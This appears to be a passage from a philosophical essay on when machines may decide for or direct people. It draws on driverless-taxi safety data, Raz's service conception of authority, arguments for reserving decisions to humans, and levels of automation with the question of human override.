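Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 perfect lifts, the hospital can be confident only that the robot drops fewer than about one patient in a hundred. To be as confident that it drops fewer than one in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 perfect lifts. The calculation holds only if the robot and the conditions stay the same. If the manufacturer updates the software halfway through, the earlier lifts are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

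In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. If one person died, the bound would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles.

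In 2016 this was a reason to doubt that test driving alone could establish that driverless cars were safe before companies sold them. A decade later, one company's cars have driven nearly all of the required distance.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

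| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentages imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93 per cent below the benchmark, and the rate for cyclists was 86 per cent below it.

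Waymo's figures do not show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone, even though its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with incapacitating injuries, and the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. The national death rate also covers every kind of road, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the rule of three requires only about 14 million miles without a serious crash.

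Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles that people drove in the same areas on the same kinds of road. It takes the human crashes from police records and adjusts the rates for the parts of each city where its taxis work. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. The published confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. But without the correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be roughly 74 per cent lower than the human rate, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap.

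The size of the advantage depends heavily on the local human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver would need a different comparison.

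Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash, as Moor's remarks on DENDRAL suggest it would. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. In front-to-rear collisions they had 88 against an expected 169, though in some of these another driver may well have run into the taxi. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

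In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the crashes Waymo's cars had from the crashes the benchmark predicts and assuming one injured person per crash. Its accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy of the benchmark.

The company has a stake in the result, but it relies on crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes their reference numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026), covering an earlier release based on 220 million miles, noted that the research had passed peer review. It also reported analysts' reservations that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

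On Moor's question about competence, there is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on city streets in five places. The evidence does not cover freeways, snowbound villages or other companies' cars. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was moving beyond the conditions it does cover by fitting its system to a new model of car and preparing to test on freeways in Dallas. Waymo could gather this evidence only by first putting the cars on public roads, based on a safety review done beforehand.

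### From better decisions to a right to direct people

A driverless taxi's record is a reason to let it drive, but the taxi gives its passenger no orders. A robot that tells people what to do needs a further justification. Raz offered one that starts from competence. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do.

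Its central claim is the normal justification thesis. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over a second is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him if he accepted the first person's directives as binding and tried to follow them than if he tried to follow those reasons directly. Raz added an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the right result is more important than deciding for oneself.

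The test applies person by person and subject by subject. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, cites Raz's example of a pharmacologist. She does not need to defer to the law on which drugs are safe to take, because she knows more than the legislators, but she may still have to defer on other matters.

Imagine a warehouse where driverless trucks share the floor with workers. At a busy crossing, a robot that receives the position of every truck tells people when to walk and when to wait. For the robot to have authority over a worker on Raz's account, all of the following must be true:

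- the worker already has reasons of her own that bear on crossing, such as staying uninjured and getting her work done;
- the robot bases its directives mainly on those reasons;
- she would comply with them better by treating the directives as binding than by looking both ways and judging for herself;
- a safe crossing matters more here than making her own decision;
- she can find out that all this is true.

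Some of these conditions are easy to meet for a robot that tells people when to cross. Everybody has a reason to avoid being run over, and few people care about using their own judgement at a crossing. If the same robot told workers when to eat lunch, it might be right about what would keep them alert, but most adults would think the choice was theirs.

The robot could be extremely competent and still fail the condition about whose reasons it serves. If the company has tuned it to move as many pallets as possible, and it makes workers wait ten minutes to save a truck two seconds, its directives are based on the company's interests and hardly at all on the workers'. Raz allowed authorities to pursue some aims their subjects do not share, but not as the main basis of their directives.

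The comparison with the worker's own judgement also requires more information than published safety records usually contain. Waymo compares its cars with an average driver, whereas Raz's test would require a comparison with this worker, who may have driven trucks across that floor for twenty years.

### Being right and having standing

Darwall rejects the inference altogether. He argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the normal justification thesis gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A man might live longer if he let his neighbour decide how much he drinks. That gives him a reason to listen to the neighbour, but it does not entitle the neighbour to order him to put down his glass or to hold him to account if he pours another.

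Raz knew that authority involves duties and not merely good advice. According to *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021), he held that one person has authority over another only if there are sufficient reasons for the second to be under duties at the first's say-so. He thought that meeting his conditions normally shows there are such reasons, but he later accepted that it is not always enough and that other moral considerations may count.

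The warehouse example can help test this disagreement. Suppose the employer installs a robot at one crossing and a stranger sneaks an identical one into another. Both are equally accurate, so workers are equally wise to heed either. A worker who ignores the employer's robot has broken a workplace rule. One who ignores the stranger's robot may have been foolish, and she has wronged a colleague if she made a truck swerve into him, but she has not disobeyed anyone entitled to direct her. A follower of Raz could insist that the stranger's robot also has authority, but that is hard to believe. Darwall seems right that standing must come from something other than accuracy. Competence still matters, because an employer who already has the standing to direct workers needs a good reason to let a robot choose the directives.

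### Whether people can know that the robot is better

Raz required that people be able to know that his conditions hold. He wrote that their obedience would be "haphazard" without a reliable belief about who has authority. Placani doubts that people can meet this requirement, for three reasons.

Placani's most general objection uses a distinction that Raz himself accepted between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes a tall ladder is stable but will not act on that belief until he has checked it. Conversely, scientists may work with a theory they do not think is true. She argues that meeting the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is.

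This makes little practical difference to the worker at the crossing. She needs to know whether to wait, and a good reason to act as if the robot had authority is enough for that. It matters more to her manager, who can justifiably punish her for disobedience only if she really had a duty to obey. Showing that she would have been better off obeying does not establish that duty.

Placani also argues that people may be unable to compare the value of getting the right result with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz replied that this objection wrongly assumes the two concerns are unrelated. But he conceded that they may often be incommensurable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they are not equal, and that it is then undetermined whether the person is subject to authority. This concession matters little at a warehouse crossing but much more when a robot tells a recovering patient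 when to get out of bed, because she may want both to recover quickly and to run her own day, and have no common scale for comparing the two.

Placani's remaining objection is that Raz never fully explained the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow. People who disagree about what is best will disagree about whether an authority has brought them closer to it. Raz answered that people need only make a reasonable inquiry, and a longer one when more is at stake. Placani considers a similar reply, that people can rely on an authority's expertise without knowing what right reason requires, but she insists that they still need some test of whether the authority has succeeded.

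This problem is more serious when the standards for a good decision are what Moor calls fuzzy rather than clear. At the crossing, almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and workers can ask for the accident figures. There is no such agreed measure for a robot that decides which patients a nurse should see first, so its users would have to examine its justifications, with all the problems that involves. In both cases, someone who always follows the robot also never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Outsiders can make that comparison, as Waymo does with police records, but then people have to trust whoever made it in order to know that the robot is better.

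### Obedience as a habit

Quigley accepts that people need some way to avoid thinking through every decision, but he rejects Raz's proposal that they exclude their own reasons. He objects that ordinary people sometimes have what he calls accidental expertise, which is information showing that an authority is wrong in a particular case, even though the authority is generally more reliable than they are. In his example, a government restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and a woman has a suffering relative a few streets away, across the boundary. The woman knows no more about pandemics than the government does, but she knows enough to doubt that the boundary should stop her.

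Raz's reply to cases like this was to distinguish clear errors from significant ones. If people could disobey whenever an authority made a significant error, they would have to judge every directive for themselves and would lose the benefit of having an authority. A clear error needs no such judgement. For example, if a long sum of whole numbers comes to a fraction, someone can see at a glance that it is wrong. Quigley answers that many errors fall between the obvious and the undetectable. He calls directives with such errors suspicious, and thinks the sensible response is to stop and think.

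One compromise is to give the authority's opinion extra weight, say 20 per cent, and then decide for oneself. Raz rejected this because, although a person makes as few mistakes as the authority when the extra weight changes her mind, she still makes mistakes at her old, higher rate when it does not. Quigley points out that this holds only if she has no further information. If she still disagrees after giving the authority extra weight, she probably knows something it does not. She could also choose to disobey only when she is, say, more than 75 per cent sure.

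Quigley's alternative is a habit of obedience. A habit is automatic, so it saves time and effort, but something unusual can interrupt it. Commuters, for example, take the same route every day without thinking until they see roadworks. After the interruption, people weigh all their reasons, including those that Raz would exclude.

His argument needs some adjustment for robots. He blames many of the law's mistakes on its being coarse-grained, because legislators have to draw lines without knowing whose cases will fall near them. The robot at the crossing gives a new directive each time, so it makes fewer mistakes of that kind. Its typical mistakes come from what its sensors miss. A worker may notice oil on the floor, or see that the truck she is waiting for has broken down and its driver's mate is waving her across. This is accidental expertise in Quigley's sense, and a worker with the right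 habit would stop and use it.

In other cases, Quigley's position is weaker because people have little time or must coordinate with others, and he admits that there is sometimes too little time to deliberate. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had good reason to be suspicious of their conflicting instructions, but they had well under a minute to think, and their safety also depended on what the other crew did. In such conditions, a rule that excludes the pilot's own view of the traffic is safer than a habit that prompts reflection. At a warehouse crossing, a worker can usually stand still while she thinks, so the habit is the better policy there, provided that she knows what the robot cannot detect and can recognise an unusual case.

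## Decisions said to belong to people however good the machine

Many critics hold that a machine should not sentence a defendant, or choose a present for someone's friend, even if nobody could fault its choice. If competence were the only test, people would keep such decisions only while they made them better than machines. At least four arguments support the critics' view, and they protect quite different decisions.

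### Weizenbaum on judges and psychiatrists

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum discussed the question of what a judge or psychiatrist knows that people cannot tell a computer. He called the very question "a monstrous obscenity". In the passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument runs roughly as follows:

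1. A computer is an outsider to human affairs, and its intelligence is alien to human concerns.
2. An outsider's bases for a decision are inappropriate to the context in which people need that decision.
3. Nobody should accept a decision about a person on inappropriate bases, even if it happens to be correct.
4. People should therefore never let computers do the work of judges or psychiatrists.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting foreign doctor may treat the sick better than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. He added that Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject the "bases" of a computer's decisions, whether that word meant its internal workings or the justifications it gives. A computer might conceivably support its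 rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

This reply refutes Weizenbaum's claim that machines "necessarily" decide on unacceptable bases. The visiting doctor is a weak example, though, because she still knows pain and the fear of death even as an outsider to the community. A more modest version of his objection still holds: some bases are unacceptable, and people should check whether a particular machine relies on them.

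One candidate is decisions based on statistical evidence about other people. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now, and so does a friend who walks past and sees a screen that looks blue. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner's mistake needs no special explanation, whereas the friend's suggests there may be something wrong with her eyesight.

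Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence for predictions, but sees a problem when the state uses it to hold someone responsible for a past act, because a penalty that does not depend on what people did will not deter them. A robot guard in a shopping centre might reasonably patrol more often where thefts are common. It should not accuse a man of stealing just because people who dress like him often steal, since it would accuse him even if he had taken nothing. The same applies to a human guard. A robot that filmed the man pocketing a watch would have the right sort of evidence, so the objection restricts which evidence can be used and does not reserve the decision for a person.

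### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) tried to explain the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons. One of their objections would apply even to a machine that always chose what a good person would choose. In a form that covers more than weapons, it is:

1. Whoever makes a grave decision about another person should make it for the reasons that make it right.
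2. A decider can act for those reasons only if it can grasp them as reasons.
3. A machine cannot grasp them, because it does not understand what is at stake.
4. A machine's grave decision therefore lacks something morally important, even when its content is right.

Suppose a judge has to choose between prison and probation, and flips a fair coin. It comes up probation, which a careful colleague would have chosen after reading the file. The defendant and the victim could both still object to how the judge decided, so it seems that reaching the right outcome is not enough.

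The coin has two defects, however. It has no understanding, and its result does not depend on the case, since it would have landed the same way whatever the defendant had done. A very good sentencing machine would have only the first defect. A judge who read the whole file, gave every consideration its proper weight, and felt nothing about the defendant might seem chilling, but it is much less obvious that her sentence would be defective. Most of what is wrong with the coin therefore appears to be that its result does not depend on the case. Purves and his co-authors could answer that even this judge knows what prison is, and the example does not show that such understanding is worthless.

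A coin can also be the right way to decide. If two patients have equal claims to the last hospital bed, a doctor who tosses a coin treats them fairly, because she has a good reason to use a procedure that doesn't depend on reasons. This suggests a strong reply to the argument, namely that people can supply the right reasons when they choose the machine. Hospital managers who adopt a robot because it saves more patients are acting for the patients' sake. Huq makes the related point that designers build their judgements into a machine when they select its data and goals. The reply is incomplete, because the managers have thought about patients in general, but perhaps nobody has thought about the particular patient affected.

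People also act for bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that weapons that cannot act for a wrong reason are preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, preferring soldiers because of their reasons makes sense only if the soldiers are ideal. The same could be true of judges, since a judge who gives a man the correct sentence out of dislike has also acted for the wrong reason.

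Purves and his co-authors call their objection a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but they say other considerations can outweigh it, such as a machine's making fewer mistakes. The objection is a good reason to choose a person when the person and the machine are about equally reliable, but it doesn't show that a decision should belong to people however good the machine becomes.

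### What a judge owes the person in the dock

The philosopher Christine Susienka looks at the matter from the side of the person whom the decision affects. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal Philosophy of AI, uses Darwall's notion of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are persons. Her main argument has these steps:

1. Judges owe recognition respect to defendants, and doctors owe it to patients.
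2. When a decision will change someone's life, showing that respect requires a person who understands what it means for that particular life to endorse the decision and take responsibility for it.
3. A machine cannot do this, and an official who only reports a machine's output does not do it.
4. A defendant or patient who receives only a machine's decision therefore misses something she has a claim to, even if human experts would have decided the same.

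The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that a defendant can appeal to a human judge's sensibilities to look beyond the letter of the law, and that the two can give each other reasons. Susienka also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is right, and she may stop asking if a machine applies it for her.

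Susienka names Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq rejects a general right of this kind. He argues that people who appeal to dignity assume without proof that human deciders respect people more than machines do. In a crowded court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may rank someone in a few minutes, discuss her failings in public and take a dislike to her. An impersonal machine could spare her that. The procedures of a criminal trial can also confuse a defendant as much as any algorithm.

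Susienka could agree that the hurried official doesn't bear the moral weight of the decision. But then she would also have to condemn much human decision making, and her argument is little help to a defendant whose real choice is between a hurried judge and a careful machine. Huq's argument also has a gap, because being spared embarrassment is different from being taken seriously, and people may want each at different times. A patient might prefer to tell a machine how much she drinks, and still want a doctor to decide with her whether to stop her treatment.

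Other people's interests and dignity matter too. Huq cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, the hearings at which courts decide whether to release a defendant. It estimated that relying on machine forecasts instead of judges could cut the rate of repeat offending among those released from 20 to 10 per cent. Huq notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence. If the estimate is right, though, giving the defendant a human decision would put the people he goes home to at greater risk.

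Some of the support for human deciders comes from concern about mistakes. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee investigated and found the error. Taylor needed someone who would listen and had the power to correct the record, but a more accurate check would also have solved her problem. Huq concludes that people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adam-Prassl, another legal scholar, similarly finds that the right to a human decision in European law has "failed on all counts", including the protection of dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency by other means.

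Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions within relationships such as doctor and patient, and leaves the public to settle exactly which ones. She accepts that a machine's advantages may sometimes justify the loss. She also allows that someone from a group the courts have treated unfairly might prefer a machine judge, and she would not stop them from having one. This suggests that people may either claim a human decision or waive it.

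Her argument also allows machines to do many tasks. A robot could examine a patient and recommend an operation, provided that a doctor who can reject the recommendation considers it for this patient, endorses it and explains it to the patient. Critics of autonomous weapons also appeal to dignity, but Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that these critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

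### A friend's present and the daily crossword

Some tasks lose their point when anyone else does them. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Kuflik, in *Computers in control*, gave the examples of selecting a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. He thought these tasks inappropriate for a computer even if it was more reliable than a person:

1. Some activities are valuable partly because a particular person does them.
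2. If somebody or something else does them, that value disappears, however good the result.
3. Selecting a friend's gift and solving one's own crossword are activities of this kind.
4. People therefore have a reason to do them themselves, even if a machine would do them better.

The argument applies to human helpers as much as to machines. A present chosen by a hired shopper shows no more thought from the giver than one chosen by a robot, and a crossword filled in by a neighbour is as useless to its owner as one filled in by a machine.

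One objection is that the person who delegates usually bears the loss, so she may choose to accept it. A woman with two jobs might let a machine choose a friend's present so that they can spend the evening together. A machine's help also doesn't always spoil the activity. A man who cannot use his hands can choose a gift himself and have a robot arm wrap it.

Outside private life, the argument applies to activities in which participation is a large part of the purpose. Suppose a machine could predict a woman's vote perfectly and cast it for her. The count would be the same, but she would have played no part in governing herself. Susienka makes a similar point, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that every mature person must help form the values by which people live together. She fears that citizens will stop feeling responsible for their societies if AI works out their preferences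 from data and acts for them.

Kuflik's argument can therefore justify preserving a voter's part in an election or a patient's part in choosing her treatment. It does little to justify protecting a professional's job, because a doctor's wish to keep making diagnoses does not outweigh saving lives.

Kuflik also reserved a more general task for people, which he called "background-oversight" responsibility. People can reasonably defer to a human or computer with greater expertise, but they must check from time to time that the expert is working as they authorised it to, and be ready to revoke its authority. There is a stronger case for keeping this task with people, however good the machine, than there is for the crossword, because people who gave it up could not discover that the machine was no longer good. Keeping it is also compatible with Moor's view that people need not be able to override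 every decision.

### Leaving the contested questions to people

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson proposed that machines should not make decisions where ethicists do not currently agree on what is right. They expected ethicists to agree about much of what robots would do, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another.

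The program GenEth learns principles from cases on which ethicists agree. It gives each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane on an empty road, and the car could take control. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving him alone scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first gives +2 for lane keeping and −2 for autonomy. The ethicists agree that the car should take over. GenEth starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other, then narrows the rule until it gives the agreed answer in all the cases.

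Anderson and Anderson tested the resulting principles on 28 dilemmas about reminding patients to take medicine, asking them to reconsider a treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the same questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without him the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, so the test is weaker evidence of how well those principles handle new situations.

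Whether these results show a consensus depends on how consensus is defined. All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 dilemmas. On the other 11, at least one disagreed, but the majority always agreed with the system. People must keep those 11 decisions if consensus requires unanimity, but if a majority is enough, as Anderson and Anderson assumed, the machine may make all 28, including whether to press a patient to change her mind about treatment, the most contested area.

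Ethicists can also agree on every case they consider and still get a bad rule. GenEth's driving principle, learned from six cases, counts an action as preferable if it is better at either keeping the car in its lane or preventing imminent harm. If a car can either stay in its lane and hit a child or swerve into an empty lane and miss her, the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything and expected more cases to refine the principle, but nobody will notice that the ethicists' agreement doesn't extend to a missing case until somebody thinks of it.

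When ethicists disagree about what a robot should do, somebody still has to choose what it does by default, and that choice may be as controversial as the original question. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse who refuses a chief physician's order to medicate an unwilling patient, and asks whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot. The robot would have to give the medicine, withhold it or fetch someone, and withholding it while waiting for help would favour the patient's wishes for a time.

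The rule is useful as a warning, but it does not settle which decisions machines may make. When ethicists disagree about a decision, designers have good reason to involve the people affected. Even if ethicists agreed, that would not answer Susienka's objection to a machine judge or give anyone the authority to take a decision away from a patient.

In the competition essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) draws the line between original decisions, which set rules, and derivative decisions, which apply them. A hospital makes an original decision when it writes guidelines for sorting emergency patients, and a nurse who follows them makes derivative ones. Alrawashdeh argues that computers cannot be moral agents and should make only decisions that trace back to a person willing to take responsibility for them.

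This boundary is easier to apply, because people can usually find out who wrote the guidelines. But Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, since judges apply existing laws, so her boundary would seem to allow the machine judge that horrified Weizenbaum. The boundary is harder to apply to a driverless car that has learned its own balance between delay and danger, because there may be no original decision to trace.

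### What people will accept

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when those decisions turned out well. They linked this aversion to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, which is close to the claim that machines cannot grasp what is at stake.

To study such reactions, researchers can describe the same action to different groups of people and change only who performs it. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo used this design with 5,904 people, randomly assigning them to scenarios about a machine or about a human. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups' judgements to the agent rather than to differences between the people in each group, but it does not show what participants assumed about the agent. Someone may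 object to a machine judge because she thinks machines make more mistakes, and better evidence of competence might change her mind. To isolate an objection in principle, researchers would have to convince participants that the machine was as accurate as the human.

Survey questions are often about something slightly different from machine decisions. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which a majority of American patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But virtual care can mean a human doctor on a screen, so the result is weak evidence of how patients feel about machine decisions.

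People sometimes reject a machine even when it has a better record than they do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. In other cases people seem to accept automation. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese points to eBay's fully automated tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. However, people with disputes may simply be the ones who trade most, and much less is at stake in a dispute over a purchase than in a prison sentence.

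Many people would also accept machines making decisions that philosophers reserve for humans. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that distrust of politicians partly explains the result. Legislators decide matters such as how much liberty is worth giving up for safety and which group's needs come first, and Moor thought computers must never set such priorities among values. If majority opinion settled what is right, the poll would be a reason to give machines the decisions he most wanted people to keep.

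Such data can still test parts of the arguments. Huq and Susienka disagree partly about how people experience decisions, and researchers could ask defendants whether they felt more humiliated by a judge or by a machine. The answers could change over time, and Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to the next generation. The answers also would not settle what a judge owes a defendant. A defendant who has never met a judge with time to listen may be content with a machine, but that would not show that the court had treated her properly.

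## Degrees of autonomy and the human power to overrule

A person and a machine can share a decision. A robot can suggest an action and wait for approval, or it can act unless somebody stops it. People who would never let a robot decide alone may accept one of these arrangements because a human is still involved, but how much protection this gives depends on what that human can actually do.

### Ten levels of automation and a fall in the kitchen

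Engineers usually describe such arrangements with a scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles (*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, 1978). According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the two did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work. The levels on their scale showed how a computer could take over part of a job while a person kept the rest.

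Suppose a home robot finds its owner, an 80-year-old woman who lives alone, lying on the kitchen floor. It could ask her what happened, wait, call her daughter or call an ambulance. The table shows how the usual shortened version of the scale applies to the decision to call an ambulance.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The robot carries on sweeping, and she has to reach the telephone |
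| 2 | Offers every alternative | It reads out everything it could do |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | It mentions only her daughter and the ambulance |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | It recommends an ambulance |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It calls an ambulance if she says yes |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | It calls in thirty seconds unless she says no |
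| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It calls and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It calls and answers if she asks what it has done |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It calls and may or may not tell her |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It calls or doesn't call, whatever she says |

If she is awake, levels 5 and 6 differ little, because she can approve or veto the call with a word. If she is unconscious, she can do neither. At level 5 the robot then leaves her on the floor without calling for help, while at level 6 it calls an ambulance. Whoever sets up the robot therefore has to decide what it should do when nobody answers, rather than just promise that "the human stays in control".

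The scale also doesn't specify which person counts as the human. If the robot waits for the daughter to approve by telephone and ignores the mother, it is at level 5 for the daughter and level 10 for the mother.

### Four stages of a decision

A single number also hides the fact that the robot does several things before anyone calls an ambulance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

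- acquiring information, as when the robot's camera and microphone pick up a shape on the floor and a groan;
- analysing it, when the robot works out whether she has fallen or is looking for an earring under the cooker;
- choosing what to do;
- carrying out the choice, by dialling the number and unlocking the front door for the crew.

A family might want the robot to do all the watching and dialling but let the mother decide whenever she can answer. Another family might object most to the camera and prefer a robot that notices nothing until she shouts for it. Both robots could get the same number on the ten-level scale.

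Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge an arrangement first by its effects on the people in it, including their workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider reliability and the severity of bad outcomes. This order makes sense because a person who has lost track of the situation can't make good use of a power to intervene.

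Experiments suggest that it matters which stage the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study in which people worked with a computer on a changing control task at various levels of automation. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as everything worked normally. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. NASA similarly teaches in its training material that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

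### What the levels leave out

Johnson and colleagues object that a higher level does not always give the robot more power. Filtering the options may give more power than picking one. At level 3, for example, the robot only narrows the choice. If it leaves the ambulance off its list and the woman is too dazed to think of one, it has had more power over the outcome than a level 5 robot that proposes an ambulance and waits for her to agree.

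They also point out that a machine is autonomous only relative to a task. The vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American race for driverless cars, could be called fully autonomous on the course but could not go to the shop for groceries. If the task is small enough, almost any machine counts as fully autonomous. Sheridan and Verplank had offered their levels for "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken them. Calling a care robot "level 6" therefore tells a buyer very little unless the seller also names the decision.

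The original table listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which, but the popular version left this out. Johnson and colleagues extended the idea into a method for designers, who should list what each party needs from the other at every step. For instance, a person may need to know the robot's reasons and degree of confidence before approving its proposal. They also noticed that one version of level 6 called for informing the human in plenty of time to stop the computer, but included no function for stopping it.

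For the woman in the kitchen, that list would be more useful than a level of autonomy. To veto the call, she must hear the robot, understand that she has thirty seconds to object, and say "no" clearly enough for it to recognise. A stroke could take away all three abilities at once.

### Whether people must always be able to overrule the machine

Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. The maxim seems natural if a machine may act first, and Moor thought it the most reasonable of the three he rejected, especially against the background of stories in which computers enslave people.

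Moor's counterexample was an imagined future in which tens of thousands of people die when humans drive cars, far fewer die when computers do, and the accident rate soars when people override the computer. He concluded that there would then be a persuasive moral argument for making an override impossible, at least in practice.

The safety record of driverless taxis has made the first half of that story realistic. The second half, that overriding the computer causes crashes, is harder to establish than Moor's wording suggests. People tend to grab the wheel when something already looks wrong, so accidents would be common after interventions even if the interventions did no harm. Researchers would have to estimate what the computer would have done in the same snowstorm or beside the same skidding lorry.

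Even with that evidence, the argument would apply only to some kinds of override. A passenger who seizes the steering wheel at seventy miles an hour endangers everybody nearby, but a company could remove the wheel and keep a button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place. Pressing the button overrides the car's decision to continue, while the car still does the driving.

Palme (1997), in *Can Computers Decide what is Right and Wrong?*, described a case that supports the opposite view. John has a heart attack in a remote summer cottage. Mary, the only person who can drive him to hospital, has drunk a little too much, and a breath-testing lock prevents her from starting the car. They have no telephone, their mobile has no signal, and John dies. Palme accepted that fitting such locks might still be right, but objected that the lock could not recognise this case as an exception, as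 a human enforcing the rule against drunk driving would have done.

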